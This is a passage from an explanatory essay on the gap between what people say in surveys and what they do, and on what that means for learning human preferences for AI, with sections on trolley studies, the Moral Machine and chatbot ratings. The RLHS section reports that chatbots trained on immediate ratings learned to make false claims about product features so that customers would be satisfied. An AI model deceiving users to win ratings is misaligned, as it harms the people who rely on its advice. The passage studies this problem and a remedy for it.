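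The university participants may have answered honestly but wanted something different from the voters. Most students would have been too young to vote in the referendums, which ended 11 years earlier, so they had no experience of the decision. The survey can't show which of these differences mattered more. Better questions would not have solved the problem, because the researchers had asked the wrong people. A reward model trained on one group's verdicts can fail in the same way when it serves another group.

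### What made the Swiss case easier

The votes are an unusually good record of what people wanted. Because the ballot was secret, voters had no reason to hide a prejudice. The researchers also knew what information voters had received in the leaflets, whereas nobody can list everything that influences most real choices, such as buying a car.

But the same features make the result harder to extend to robots or cars. The voters were judging a written description, so the survey could show respondents practically the same thing, with almost no room for depiction error. A passenger in a real car notices acceleration, noise and other people's reactions, and a clip leaves much of this out. The main sample had also made this kind of decision before, and *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* reports that familiarity helps predict the size of the bias.

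The test was hard in other respects. More than ten years separated the votes from the survey, though other polls suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities had stayed fairly stable. People might also give respectable answers instead of true ones on a subject like discrimination by origin.

### Employers who treated Turkish names differently in practice

In a similar test with German employers, survey answers did not predict behaviour. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to firms advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they invited the same firms to a survey. The 480 employers who completed it each judged eight invented applicants, whose cover letters, CVs and school certificates closely resembled those in the applications.

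A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the real applications but made no difference in the survey. Applicants who had dropped out of university did slightly, but not significantly, better than other school leavers in reality and 5 points worse in the survey. Yet the average invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, which included some less qualified applicants. By contrast, the Swiss survey gave accurate effects but an inaccurate average.

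Forster and Neugebauer expected survey answers to match real decisions more closely among employers who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, or who put more effort into the survey, but neither group's answers did. The results were also the same when they looked only at firms that had taken part in both stages, although 480 applications are too few to measure a 7-point difference precisely.

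Both studies concerned discrimination by origin, so the sensitivity of the topic can't explain why only one survey predicted real decisions. Employers in the survey had about half a minute of quiet to consider each applicant, while a real application arrives on a working day among many others. Inviting an applicant also takes a firm's time and money, and Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may better predict decisions that require less of either.

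### Hypothetical bias in four fields

The Swiss survey is a type of choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that compared such choices with more realistic ones. Nearly twice as many studies found evidence of hypothetical bias as found the bias to be negligible, but the results varied greatly by field.

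| Field | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | Seven found little or no bias |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Eleven found strong evidence of bias |
| Transport | 14 | All but two found bias |

Haghani and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors take questions about health more seriously than shoppers take questions about pasta. The health studies also used different methods. Most compared survey answers with actual treatments or vaccinations, and all ten took the answers and choices from the same people, who may try to keep the two consistent.

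Across fields, people often misjudged whether they would buy or take part at all, but were more accurate about trade-offs between attributes. In a study of beef steaks, participants overstated how likely they were to buy one, but not how much more they would pay for one type than for another. A study of salmon had a similar result. Similarly, the Swiss survey predicted the effects of attributes better than it predicted the rejection rate.

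Hypothetical and real choices also tend to differ in scale, meaning the same attributes predict one set of choices more consistently than the other. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference in scale multiplies every value by the same number, which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

The familiar tendency to overstate payments often reverses in transport, where drivers tend to say they would pay less to save time than they really do. In one laboratory experiment, the value people placed on avoiding a hypothetical unexpected wait was 70% of the value they placed on avoiding a real one. A possible explanation is the hot-cold empathy gap, people's tendency when calm to underestimate how strongly they will feel in an unpleasant moment. In a brain-scanning experiment, people likewise paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the choice was real.

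The same gap could lead a rater at a desk to approve of a manoeuvre that would frighten them as a passenger.

### Remedies tested on choice experiments

The second part of Haghani and colleagues' *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* covers 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy for this bias. About half had no real choices for comparison and only checked whether the remedy changed people's answers. If a remedy changed nothing, it may have failed, or there may have been no bias to remove.

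Warning people about exaggeration usually lowered the amounts they said they would pay, but comparisons with real purchases gave mixed results. Asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced the bias in some studies, but adjusting poorly for certainty could increase it. Having people swear an oath to answer honestly made no difference to the amounts they said they would pay in three of four choice experiments.

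Honesty priming is a less direct method, in which people unscramble sentences containing words about honesty before they take the survey. In one food experiment this brought hypothetical payments into line with real ones, but a study of environmental policy found no significant effect. Another food study removed or reduced the bias by repeatedly reminding people that they could choose none of the options.

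Giving people a night to think lowered the amounts they said they would pay for vaccines. But in a study of cash payments for better hygiene in Africa, people with time to think gave answers further from what they later did. More thought doesn't help if people lack the information or experience they need.

For judgments of AI behaviour, the most promising remedy may be to base each question on something the person has experienced. For example, a researcher can ask commuters whether they would still choose their usual journey if it took ten minutes longer. In one test, this method gave a value of travel time statistically indistinguishable from the value in real choices, while an ordinary survey gave one that was too low. The same approach could work for clips of a familiar drive, but not for a kind of accident that nobody has experienced.

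Haghani and colleagues recommend that researchers use at least one remedy as standard practice. They also describe combining survey answers with real choices where both exist, which often predicts behaviour better than survey answers alone.

### Choices or written instructions for an AI agent

People can also tell an AI system directly what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI system learns more from people's instructions or from their choices. Their 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, while able to see their earlier choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents.

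Two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices. One received only the participant's first 13 choices, and the other received only the instructions. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71% (p < 0.001), compared with 65% for an agent with no information about the participant. With just two earlier choices, predictions were as accurate as with the instructions, as long as those choices came from the more difficult pairs.

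Money was at stake in both methods. At the end, a program randomly selected one of four sets of choices and paid out one lottery from it. One set was the participant's own, and the other three came from AI agents, one of which used the kind of information the participant had chosen to rely on. Participants therefore had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. But because both methods involved real money, the experiment compares two ways of expressing a preference and doesn't measure hypothetical bias.

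The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the agent that saw the choices. Choices outperformed instructions most for people whose preferences were hard to summarise. For example, some people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a simple rule about risk doesn't fit both answers. Among people who showed no such patterns, the two methods did about equally well.

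When an agent had both kinds of information and they conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 did in 49%.

For 46% of participants, the agent with the choices made more correct predictions. The agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. These shares probably overstate how much people differ, because a single question out of 13 was enough to break a tie. Someone may be in the 28% only because of a chance result on one lottery.

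Participants were also poor at telling which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% relied on the better agent, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Luck partly determined which agent did better, so even someone with perfect self-knowledge would sometimes have chosen the wrong one. But participants also greatly overestimated the difference between the agents, and those who relied on their instructions typically expected them to do better than their choices, although on average their choices did better.

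## Moral dilemmas answered on paper and acted on

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists have used such dilemmas for decades, and the ReQueST paper uses the trolley problem as an example of an informative query. Until recently, hardly anyone had checked whether people do what they say they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested this with mice in place of human victims, because people who had agreed to be harmed would no longer be unwilling victims.

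### Five mice or one

Students at Ghent University in Belgium first considered ten imaginary dilemmas online, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several and, separately, how appropriate it would be to refuse. One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electric-shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

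Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button and 16% let the shock go to the five mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation, and 66% of them said they would press the button. The hypothetical answers correctly predicted the majority's choice but underestimated the size of that majority by 18 percentage points (p = 0.017).

The earlier ratings predicted whether students who only imagined the mice said they would press the button, but did not significantly predict who pressed it in the laboratory. Questionnaires on empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of thinking didn't predict this either. However, students whose ratings had shown more willingness to sacrifice one person pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

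### What a missing correlation can show

Bostyn and colleagues measured the link between ratings and choices with odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that each extra point on the rating scale doubles the odds of pressing the button, for instance from 3:1 (a 75% chance) to 6:1 (86%). An odds ratio of 1 means no link. The table shows the main results, including one from a later re-analysis. The last column gives the approximate range of values compatible with the data, calculated from the published figures.

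| Choice | Earlier answers used to predict it | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined mice | Rating of sacrificing one | 2.14 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Mice in the laboratory | Rating of sacrificing one | 1.35 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Mice in the laboratory | Rating of sacrificing one minus rating of refusing | 1.62 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

The first result is statistically significant and the second isn't, but both ranges include every value from 1.1 to 2.7. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference between the two results directly and found it was not significant (p = 0.32). They calculated that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the experiment can't show whether the two links differ, but they warn against concluding that the links are equally strong. They compare that conclusion to a drug company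 combining a failed trial of a new drug with a small trial of an effective treatment, then claiming that both work.

The last row of the table comes from Plunkett and Greene (2019), who argue that a person choosing between two options compares them, so the natural predictor is the difference between the two ratings. Using this difference gives a borderline result (p = 0.063), which becomes significant if the test counts only a link in the expected direction. In the original analysis, the data favoured no link by a factor of 5.61, but with the difference score they favoured neither a link nor the absence of one.

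Bostyn and Roets object that the difference score discards information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds both inappropriate. The score also weights the two ratings equally, whereas the original analysis could weight them separately. The Bradley-Terry formula supports Plunkett and Greene here, since only the difference between two values affects the choice. But a respondent's "4" for sacrificing one person may not mean as much as a "4" for refusing, so the difference between ratings may be a poor estimate of the difference in values.

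Answers to dilemmas may therefore still be related to conduct, but the data suggest they would be of little use for predicting what an individual will do in this situation. Even an odds ratio of 1.62 would raise the chance of pressing the button only from 84% to about 89%, and someone who predicted that every student would press it would already be right 84% of the time.

### Did the students believe in the shocks?

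A student who suspected a trick might press the button without much thought. Students were asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, and their average answer was 55%. That is a lot of doubt for an experiment that depends on people believing in the harm. But the figure may overstate their doubt at the time, because they answered after the timer had run out and nothing had happened.

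Only 12 students said they had been completely certain, and only four of those reported no discomfort. Average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7, and 59 students gave the maximum. Removing the most sceptical students did not change the results, and scepticism did not affect the link between ratings and choices.

Doubt could still have contributed to the high share who pressed the button. If the shock has a 50% chance of being real, pressing the button reduces the expected number of mice in pain from 2.5 to 0.5, so someone who cares only about results has the same reason to press it. But someone who refuses to cause harm may find it easier to press a button that might do nothing. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, criticised the deception and pointed out that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems. In one of their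 experiments, people could redirect meals among children in an orphanage. Bostyn and Roets consider that a different kind of choice, because the experiment provided extra meals whatever people did and the children were on another continent.

### Were dilemmas meant to forecast conduct?

Plunkett and Greene's broader objection is that trolley problems are better for studying how people make moral judgments than for predicting what they will do. Most people approve of diverting the tram with a switch but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person and save five. This contrast suggests that two mental processes are at work. One weighs costs and benefits, and the other is an emotional reaction to causing harm, which is stronger when the harm involves pushing someone.

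On this view, a dilemma resembles an optical illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal with differently shaped arrowheads. This effect reveals something about how vision works, though it can't be used to tell who needs glasses. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion respond to the footbridge case much as the theory predicts. Plunkett and Greene see this as an indirect link to real life, since these patients also have moral difficulties outside the laboratory.

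This is a good defence of using trolley problems to study the mind, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to use the answers as instructions for a machine. The mouse experiment also raises a difficulty for the theory, because a real victim should provoke a stronger emotional reaction and make people less willing to cause harm. Yet more students pressed the button when the mice were in front of them. Bostyn and Roets reply that comparing a real dilemma with an imaginary one can also reveal mental processes, just as comparing the switch and footbridge dilemmas does.

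### Shocks for people, and lives at a distance

Bostyn and colleagues later ran the experiment with human recipients. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people or a third person would receive a painful but safe electric shock. The recipients were working with the researchers, and the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that, to spare the pair, a participant had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder.

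Participants had answered imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier. The research paper reports that these answers "moderately" predicted what they did, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either description fits the mouse data better than no connection. Doubts that the shocks were real can't explain the result, at least in the second round, because by then participants had watched the recipients receive them.

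When participants faced the same choice again in that second round, about a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that a person's first decision didn't predict their second. Chance alone can explain why two thirds repeated their choice. If 80% of people chose to act each time, with no link between their two choices, 68% would still choose the same option twice. The second round wasn't an exact repetition, because the first had changed the situation. Even so, if a real decision didn't predict another one made minutes later, it would be unreasonable to expect answers about an imaginary tram to predict conduct well.

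Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that answers to hypothetical dilemmas can have some predictive power years later. He took 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier and asked them whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' $1 payments. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to choose the smaller loss of payments. But some scenarios had an obviously worse option, such as destroying three payments to save one, so part of the link may reflect how carefully people read the questions. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking chose the obviously worse option less often.

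In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) asked participants whether to redirect a €380 donation for tuberculosis treatment from one Indian state to another. In the first state, it would pay to treat five people, which saves one life on average. In the second, the researchers would triple it and save three lives. An animation showed the choice as a skull moving along a track towards three figures, with a lever to divert it towards one. Some participants knew that the choice was imaginary. For the others, each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, and the researchers carried out 23, saving an estimated 53 lives.

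Real stakes made no significant difference to whether people left the donation where it was, and so let three people die instead of one (24% when lives were at stake, 21% when they weren't, p = 0.48). This choice had a correlation of 0.50 with the same person's answer to the classic trolley problem, but at most 0.16 with whether they would lie, pay a bribe or make a repugnant statement to secure a donation for children with cancer. A person's answer to one dilemma may therefore carry over to a real dilemma of the same form without revealing a general moral rule that a machine could apply elsewhere.

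There may have been no gap in the tuberculosis experiment because the real and imaginary versions looked identical on screen and only the stakes differed. Students in the mouse experiment either read a paragraph or stood in front of live animals while a clock counted down. The 18-point gap there could come from the realism of the scene as much as from the consequences.

Another possible reason is that participants in the tuberculosis experiment had no money of their own to lose. Bénabou and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could keep money or give it up to save a life. In that version, people behaved very differently when the choice was real, even though the chance that a decision would count was similarly low.

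### Paying to spare a stranger

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had already found a very large gap between what people said and what they did when choosing between money and someone else's pain. They gave each participant £20 to keep or spend on protecting another person from 20 electric shocks. Spending £1 prevented one shock, and spending less made it milder. At the end, a program would multiply whatever remained by up to ten, so a participant could take home as much as £200. Participants met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock themselves. They then watched video of the person's hand as each shock arrived, which they believed was live but the researchers had filmed in advance.

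The 20 people who made the choice with real shocks kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The researchers also described the experiment to 88 others, and 74% of them wrongly predicted that people would be more protective when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap comes from how the question was asked. The short description asked people whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and spread are exactly what you would get if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. People in the real experiment made 20 separate decisions and could compromise, for example by paying 40p each time for a milder shock. Someone who would refuse to keep the full £20 at a stranger's expense might still keep a little in each decision.

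FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more imaginary versions, each more detailed than the last. The first was a longer written description. In the second, people made all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept significantly more money at each step, and the amount they kept in the third version did not differ significantly from the amount kept in the real experiment.

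The researchers' explanation is that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation. The rule against hurting others is familiar and comes to mind easily, even when nobody will be hurt. People find it harder to feel the temptation of £200 until they have watched the balance on the screen for several rounds. A more detailed description makes the money as tempting as usual, which reduces the hot-cold empathy gap.

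Detail may also have corrected people's idea of the harm. Someone reading about "painful electric shocks" may imagine something terrible, but participants in the real experiment rated the sample shock at only 3.25 out of 10 for pain. The sample was the mildest shock, so it could equally have misled them about the stronger ones. Either effect would explain the otherwise surprising result that people kept more money after meeting the person they were going to hurt.

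The answers in the most realistic hypothetical version matched the real choices, even though nothing depended on the answers. The gap in this experiment therefore probably came less from the lack of consequences than from the poor description. If so, a more faithful depiction could sometimes substitute for real stakes. But only 15 people took part in the most realistic version and 20 in the real one, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about £3.

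### What should the car do?

All of these experiments asked people what they would do themselves, whereas surveys about self-driving cars ask what a machine should do. The largest is the Moral Machine, an online game with which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). In each scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the player chooses who will die by picking one of two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving.

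The game varied the number of victims and whether they were human, young, female, physically fit or of high social status. It also varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated the effect of each attribute with the same kind of analysis that Hainmueller and colleagues applied to invented citizenship applicants. The strongest preferences were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so a car maker that followed the worldwide average would go against opinion in some places.

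The players chose to visit the website, and many were young men, so even 40 million answers don't represent the world's population. The game also made players choose between two sets of victims, so a player who believed that age should make no difference couldn't ask the car to ignore it. A forced choice greatly exaggerated one preference in the Swiss survey, and it could have done the same here. Outcomes are also less certain in real crashes than in the pictures. A car would have to act on estimates, such as a 30% risk to its passenger against a 10% risk to each of two pedestrians, and the answers don't show how people want it to weigh those risks.

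Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had earlier asked whether people would want to own the self-driving car they approved of. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports six online surveys of almost 2,000 Americans. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. People wanted others to buy cars that minimise deaths, but preferred a car that would protect its passengers for themselves.

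They were equally reluctant to have the government require such sacrifices. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the requirement and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation could lead to more deaths if it delays the adoption of cars that would prevent many ordinary accidents. The surveys compare what people approve of with what they say they would buy. They don't compare either answer with real purchases, and people's stated intentions to buy are often inaccurate.

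### Judging an act and performing it

People in the car surveys can, without contradicting themselves, want every car to minimise deaths and still prefer to buy one that protects its passengers. Suppose a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a person doesn't know which of the 11 they will be. Their chance of dying is 1 in 11 if the car sacrifices its passenger and 10 in 11 if it protects the passenger, so they have good reason to want every car to minimise deaths. But a buyer knows that their own car's rule will matter to them mainly when they are inside it, which gives them a selfish reason to prefer protection whatever everyone else drives.

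The right question depends on the decision. A regulator choosing a rule for all cars needs to know which rule people approve of, while a manufacturer forecasting sales needs to know what people will buy, and the answer to one question can't replace the answer to the other.

Bostyn and colleagues measured three things: how appropriate students judged certain acts to be, whether students said they would press the button, and whether students in front of the cages actually pressed it. The 18-point gap is between what students said they would do and what they did. The weak link is between their moral judgments and what they did. A student can think it right to spare the five mice and still freeze, or press the button and regret it.

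Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) note in their commentary on the mouse experiment that few people ever face such a dilemma, but many have to judge someone who did. Jurors and voters are in that position, and so are people who label clips of a self-driving car.

People often mispredict their own acts because of things like temptation, fear, embarrassment or the effort of acting, which don't affect someone judging a machine. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, participants kept most of their money and let a stranger receive shocks. If a household robot faced the same choice, its owner would probably not want it to do what the participants did. Almost everyone protected the stranger when answering on paper, and those answers might be the better guide to what the robot should do, even though they predicted people's actual choices very badly. A system trained only on actual choices would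 learn people's lapses as well as their values.

So a gap between what people say they would do and what they do doesn't by itself show whether their views on what a machine should do are reliable. None of these experiments makes the relevant comparison, between a Moral Machine player's verdict on an imaginary crash and their verdict on a real one that a car has caused. The two verdicts could differ, for example because a real victim has a name and a family, or because the player had never considered that a rule favouring the young would apply to their own parents.

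The cause of a gap between hypothetical and real choices matters too. If participants kept their money because they were greedy, a designer has reason to disregard their conduct. But if they kept it partly because they had felt the sample shock and found it mild, they were acting on information that people reading a description lacked, and the designer should take their conduct into account.

What people do can also reveal a value that a single question leaves out. Many participants who changed their choice between rounds of real shocks explained that they wanted to share the pain fairly, so they were not necessarily being inconsistent. The Moral Machine treats every crash as a separate event, but a fleet of cars would apply the same rule thousands of times. If that rule always put the same group at risk, people might object to the pattern even if they had approved of each decision.

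## Chatbot advice rated before and after its results are known

The surveys about self-driving cars asked people to judge crashes that never happened. People who rate a chatbot have had a real conversation with it, so they don't have to imagine its behaviour. But if they asked which laptop to buy or whether to leave a job, the value of the advice depends on what happens afterwards, and they usually rate it before they find out. The main risk is therefore foresight error, where raters wrongly predict how the advice will turn out.

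### A rating that is partly a forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. An online shop offers three, at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The customer can see only the prices, but the shop's chatbot also has the specifications, which show that all three are only 4K. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of conversations tells the customer that the two cheaper sets have 8K. The customer buys the cheapest, pleased to have saved $465.

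Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no television 0. If the customer thinks the chatbot's claim is true with probability p, then

expected value of buying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A customer who is 95% sure expects a value of 0.9. An honest chatbot would have explained that none of the sets has 8K, leaving the customer with a value of 0. If customers rate the service by what they expect from it, the false claim earns the better rating, although the purchase is worth −1. Training on these ratings makes false claims more common even if nobody wants a dishonest chatbot.

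Liang and colleagues express this with two definitions. Both start from the utility of whatever follows the conversation:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here each r is how good one step is for the person, γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less, and N is how many steps ahead the sum goes. The foresight value is the average of U over the situations the person believes they may be in, and the hindsight value is the average over the situations that are possible according to a simulator. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the person believes, but if the simulator has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

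### Adding an outcome before the rating

RLHS, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", delays the rating until the customer has seen a simulated result. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, for instance that the television has only 4K resolution, and the customer rates the service.

In the driving and robot studies, the simulator generated the behaviour that people judged. Here, people have to imagine the outcome of the advice anyway, and the simulator replaces their guess with one that the chatbot has not influenced. Adding a simulated outcome can therefore make a judgment more faithful to the real result. It introduces some depiction error but reduces foresight error, which is worthwhile if the simulator predicts better than a customer who has just heard a sales pitch.

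To create training data, Liang and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its purchase decisions and chose the shop with the better service. Each chatbot trained on 10,000 such comparisons. In one version, the customer chose the shop right after the conversations. In another, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. In a third, called oracle hindsight, it received the full information.

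The researchers knew every product's features, so they could also calculate a true utility for each customer:

| What the customer did | True utility |
|---|---|
| Bought nothing | 0 |
| Bought an item without the required feature | −1 |
| Bought a suitable item, with no concern about price | 1 |
| Bought a suitable item and wanted the lowest price | Price of the cheapest suitable item ÷ price paid |

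A customer who needs a television that plays 3D films and pays $1,807 when another suitable set costs $1,475 gets a utility of 0.82.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The next table shows the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Of the two training methods, PPO uses a reward model and DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

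| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Utility cannot be lower than −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed. Yet their satisfaction was near the top of the scale, so a shop that chose its chatbot by satisfaction would choose this one.

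The effects also appeared outside shopping. Another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, was right 57% of the time on a test of spotting made-up answers before either kind of training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after RLHS. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and again finds that training on simulated outcomes gives better results.

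All these customers were language models. To check whether they could stand in for people, Liang and colleagues gave 10 of the scenarios to people, with 30 people per scenario. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all 10, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but matching on all 10 scenarios is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 75%. A majority vote also doesn't show how much individual customers differ.

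### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test the trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They could ask about the feature or the price before buying something or leaving, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

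| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings showed no clear difference. Their second ratings differed by more than a point, and this difference was highly significant, as were the differences in utility and regret. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave false information in 80% of the scenarios, while the one trained with RLHS did so in none.

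People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher first ratings, at the end of the conversation, also tended to have higher true utility. For the other chatbot there was no significant link (p = 0.47), which would be expected if training had taught it to get good ratings from customers who were about to make bad purchases. A developer may therefore find raters reliable when testing them on an honest chatbot, then lose that reliability by training on their ratings.

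The study had 200 participants but only 10 scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the 10 people who had the same scenario and chatbot chose among the same replies. The significance tests show that people reacted differently to these replies, but are weaker evidence about how the chatbots would behave in new conversations. Participants also did not spend money or receive a television. The researchers describe the second rating as a measure of long-term satisfaction, but people gave it within a session of about five minutes, after reading one fact about an imaginary purchase. The experiment shows that people change their verdict when they learn that a chatbot has misled them, but not how they would feel after owning the wrong television for a year.

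### Can the simulator be wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS works even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence its errors and has no incentive to try. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes instead of the model ten times its size. True utility after PPO training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

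That is good evidence that occasional mistakes do little harm. But the simulator only had to predict whether a product had a particular feature, and nothing suggests that the smaller model's mistakes favoured one kind of product. Mistakes that favour one kind are more dangerous, because the chatbot still influences which product people buy.

Suppose that a customer wants a television that will last five years. A cheap set lasts that long half the time and an expensive one 85% of the time, but the simulator puts the cheap set at 90%. With 1 for a set that lasts and −1 for one that doesn't, the values are as follows:

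| | Value in the simulator | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap set | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Expensive set | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Customers who buy the cheap set see better simulated outcomes, so training rewards a chatbot for recommending it. The chatbot can benefit from this error without causing or hiding it, just as an agent can benefit from a gap in a simulated wall. Withholding the conversation from the simulator prevents the chatbot from exploiting it by talking up an outcome, but not by steering people towards outcomes that the simulator already overrates.

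Keeping the two separate is also harder for other kinds of advice. To simulate a purchase, the simulator needs only the customer's choice of television. If someone asks how to raise a grievance with their manager, the result depends on the words the chatbot suggests, so the simulator has to process them. A persuasive but bad letter might then bias the simulator in its favour too.

Partial hindsight can also miss bad advice, as Liang and colleagues show with a failure of their own method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The RLHS chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and the simulated outcome confirmed that its racks were adjustable. By the researchers' rule, the purchase had a utility of 0.81, but the customer never found out about the cheaper machine and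 had no reason to complain. A customer whom a chatbot talked out of a good purchase wouldn't discover the mistake either, because customers who buy nothing receive no new information. Oracle hindsight would reveal both mistakes, but outside an experiment people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### What the proof covers

The mathematical result behind RLHS concerns how far ahead the evaluator can see. If every reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, then showing N steps of the outcome misjudges the difference between two chatbots' true utilities by at most

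γᴺ⁺¹ × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 when N is 0, about 6.3 when N is 10 and about 0.09 when N is 50. The theorem then assumes that the evaluator chooses between outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough steps, their choices get arbitrarily close to those of an evaluator who could see the entire future.

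The limit shrinks slowly if late consequences matter nearly as much as early ones. With γ = 0.99, the same 50 steps leave a possible error of about 120. Advice about pensions or smoking is like this, because most of the consequences come decades later. The formula for choices can also fail, because an evaluator who likes a chatbot's warm tone may forgive a bad outcome, and one who is angry about bad luck may blame good advice.

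The proof bounds the error from cutting the outcome short, but not the error from showing the wrong outcome, so the claim that a flawed simulator is good enough rests on the argument about incentives and the experiment with the smaller model. The proof also doesn't account for false hopes. It treats an immediate rating as the case where N is 0, in which the evaluator ignores the future, but the customer who wanted 8K was thinking about the future and had been misled about it.

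### Outside annotators and the person with the problem

Developers often pay annotators to judge answers to other people's questions, so the annotators have to guess both what the user needed and what the advice would lead to. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), researchers collected ratings from people who had talked to a chatbot and from outsiders told to judge the dialogue as if they were the users. The outsiders' judgments were therefore partly hypothetical, even though the conversations were real.

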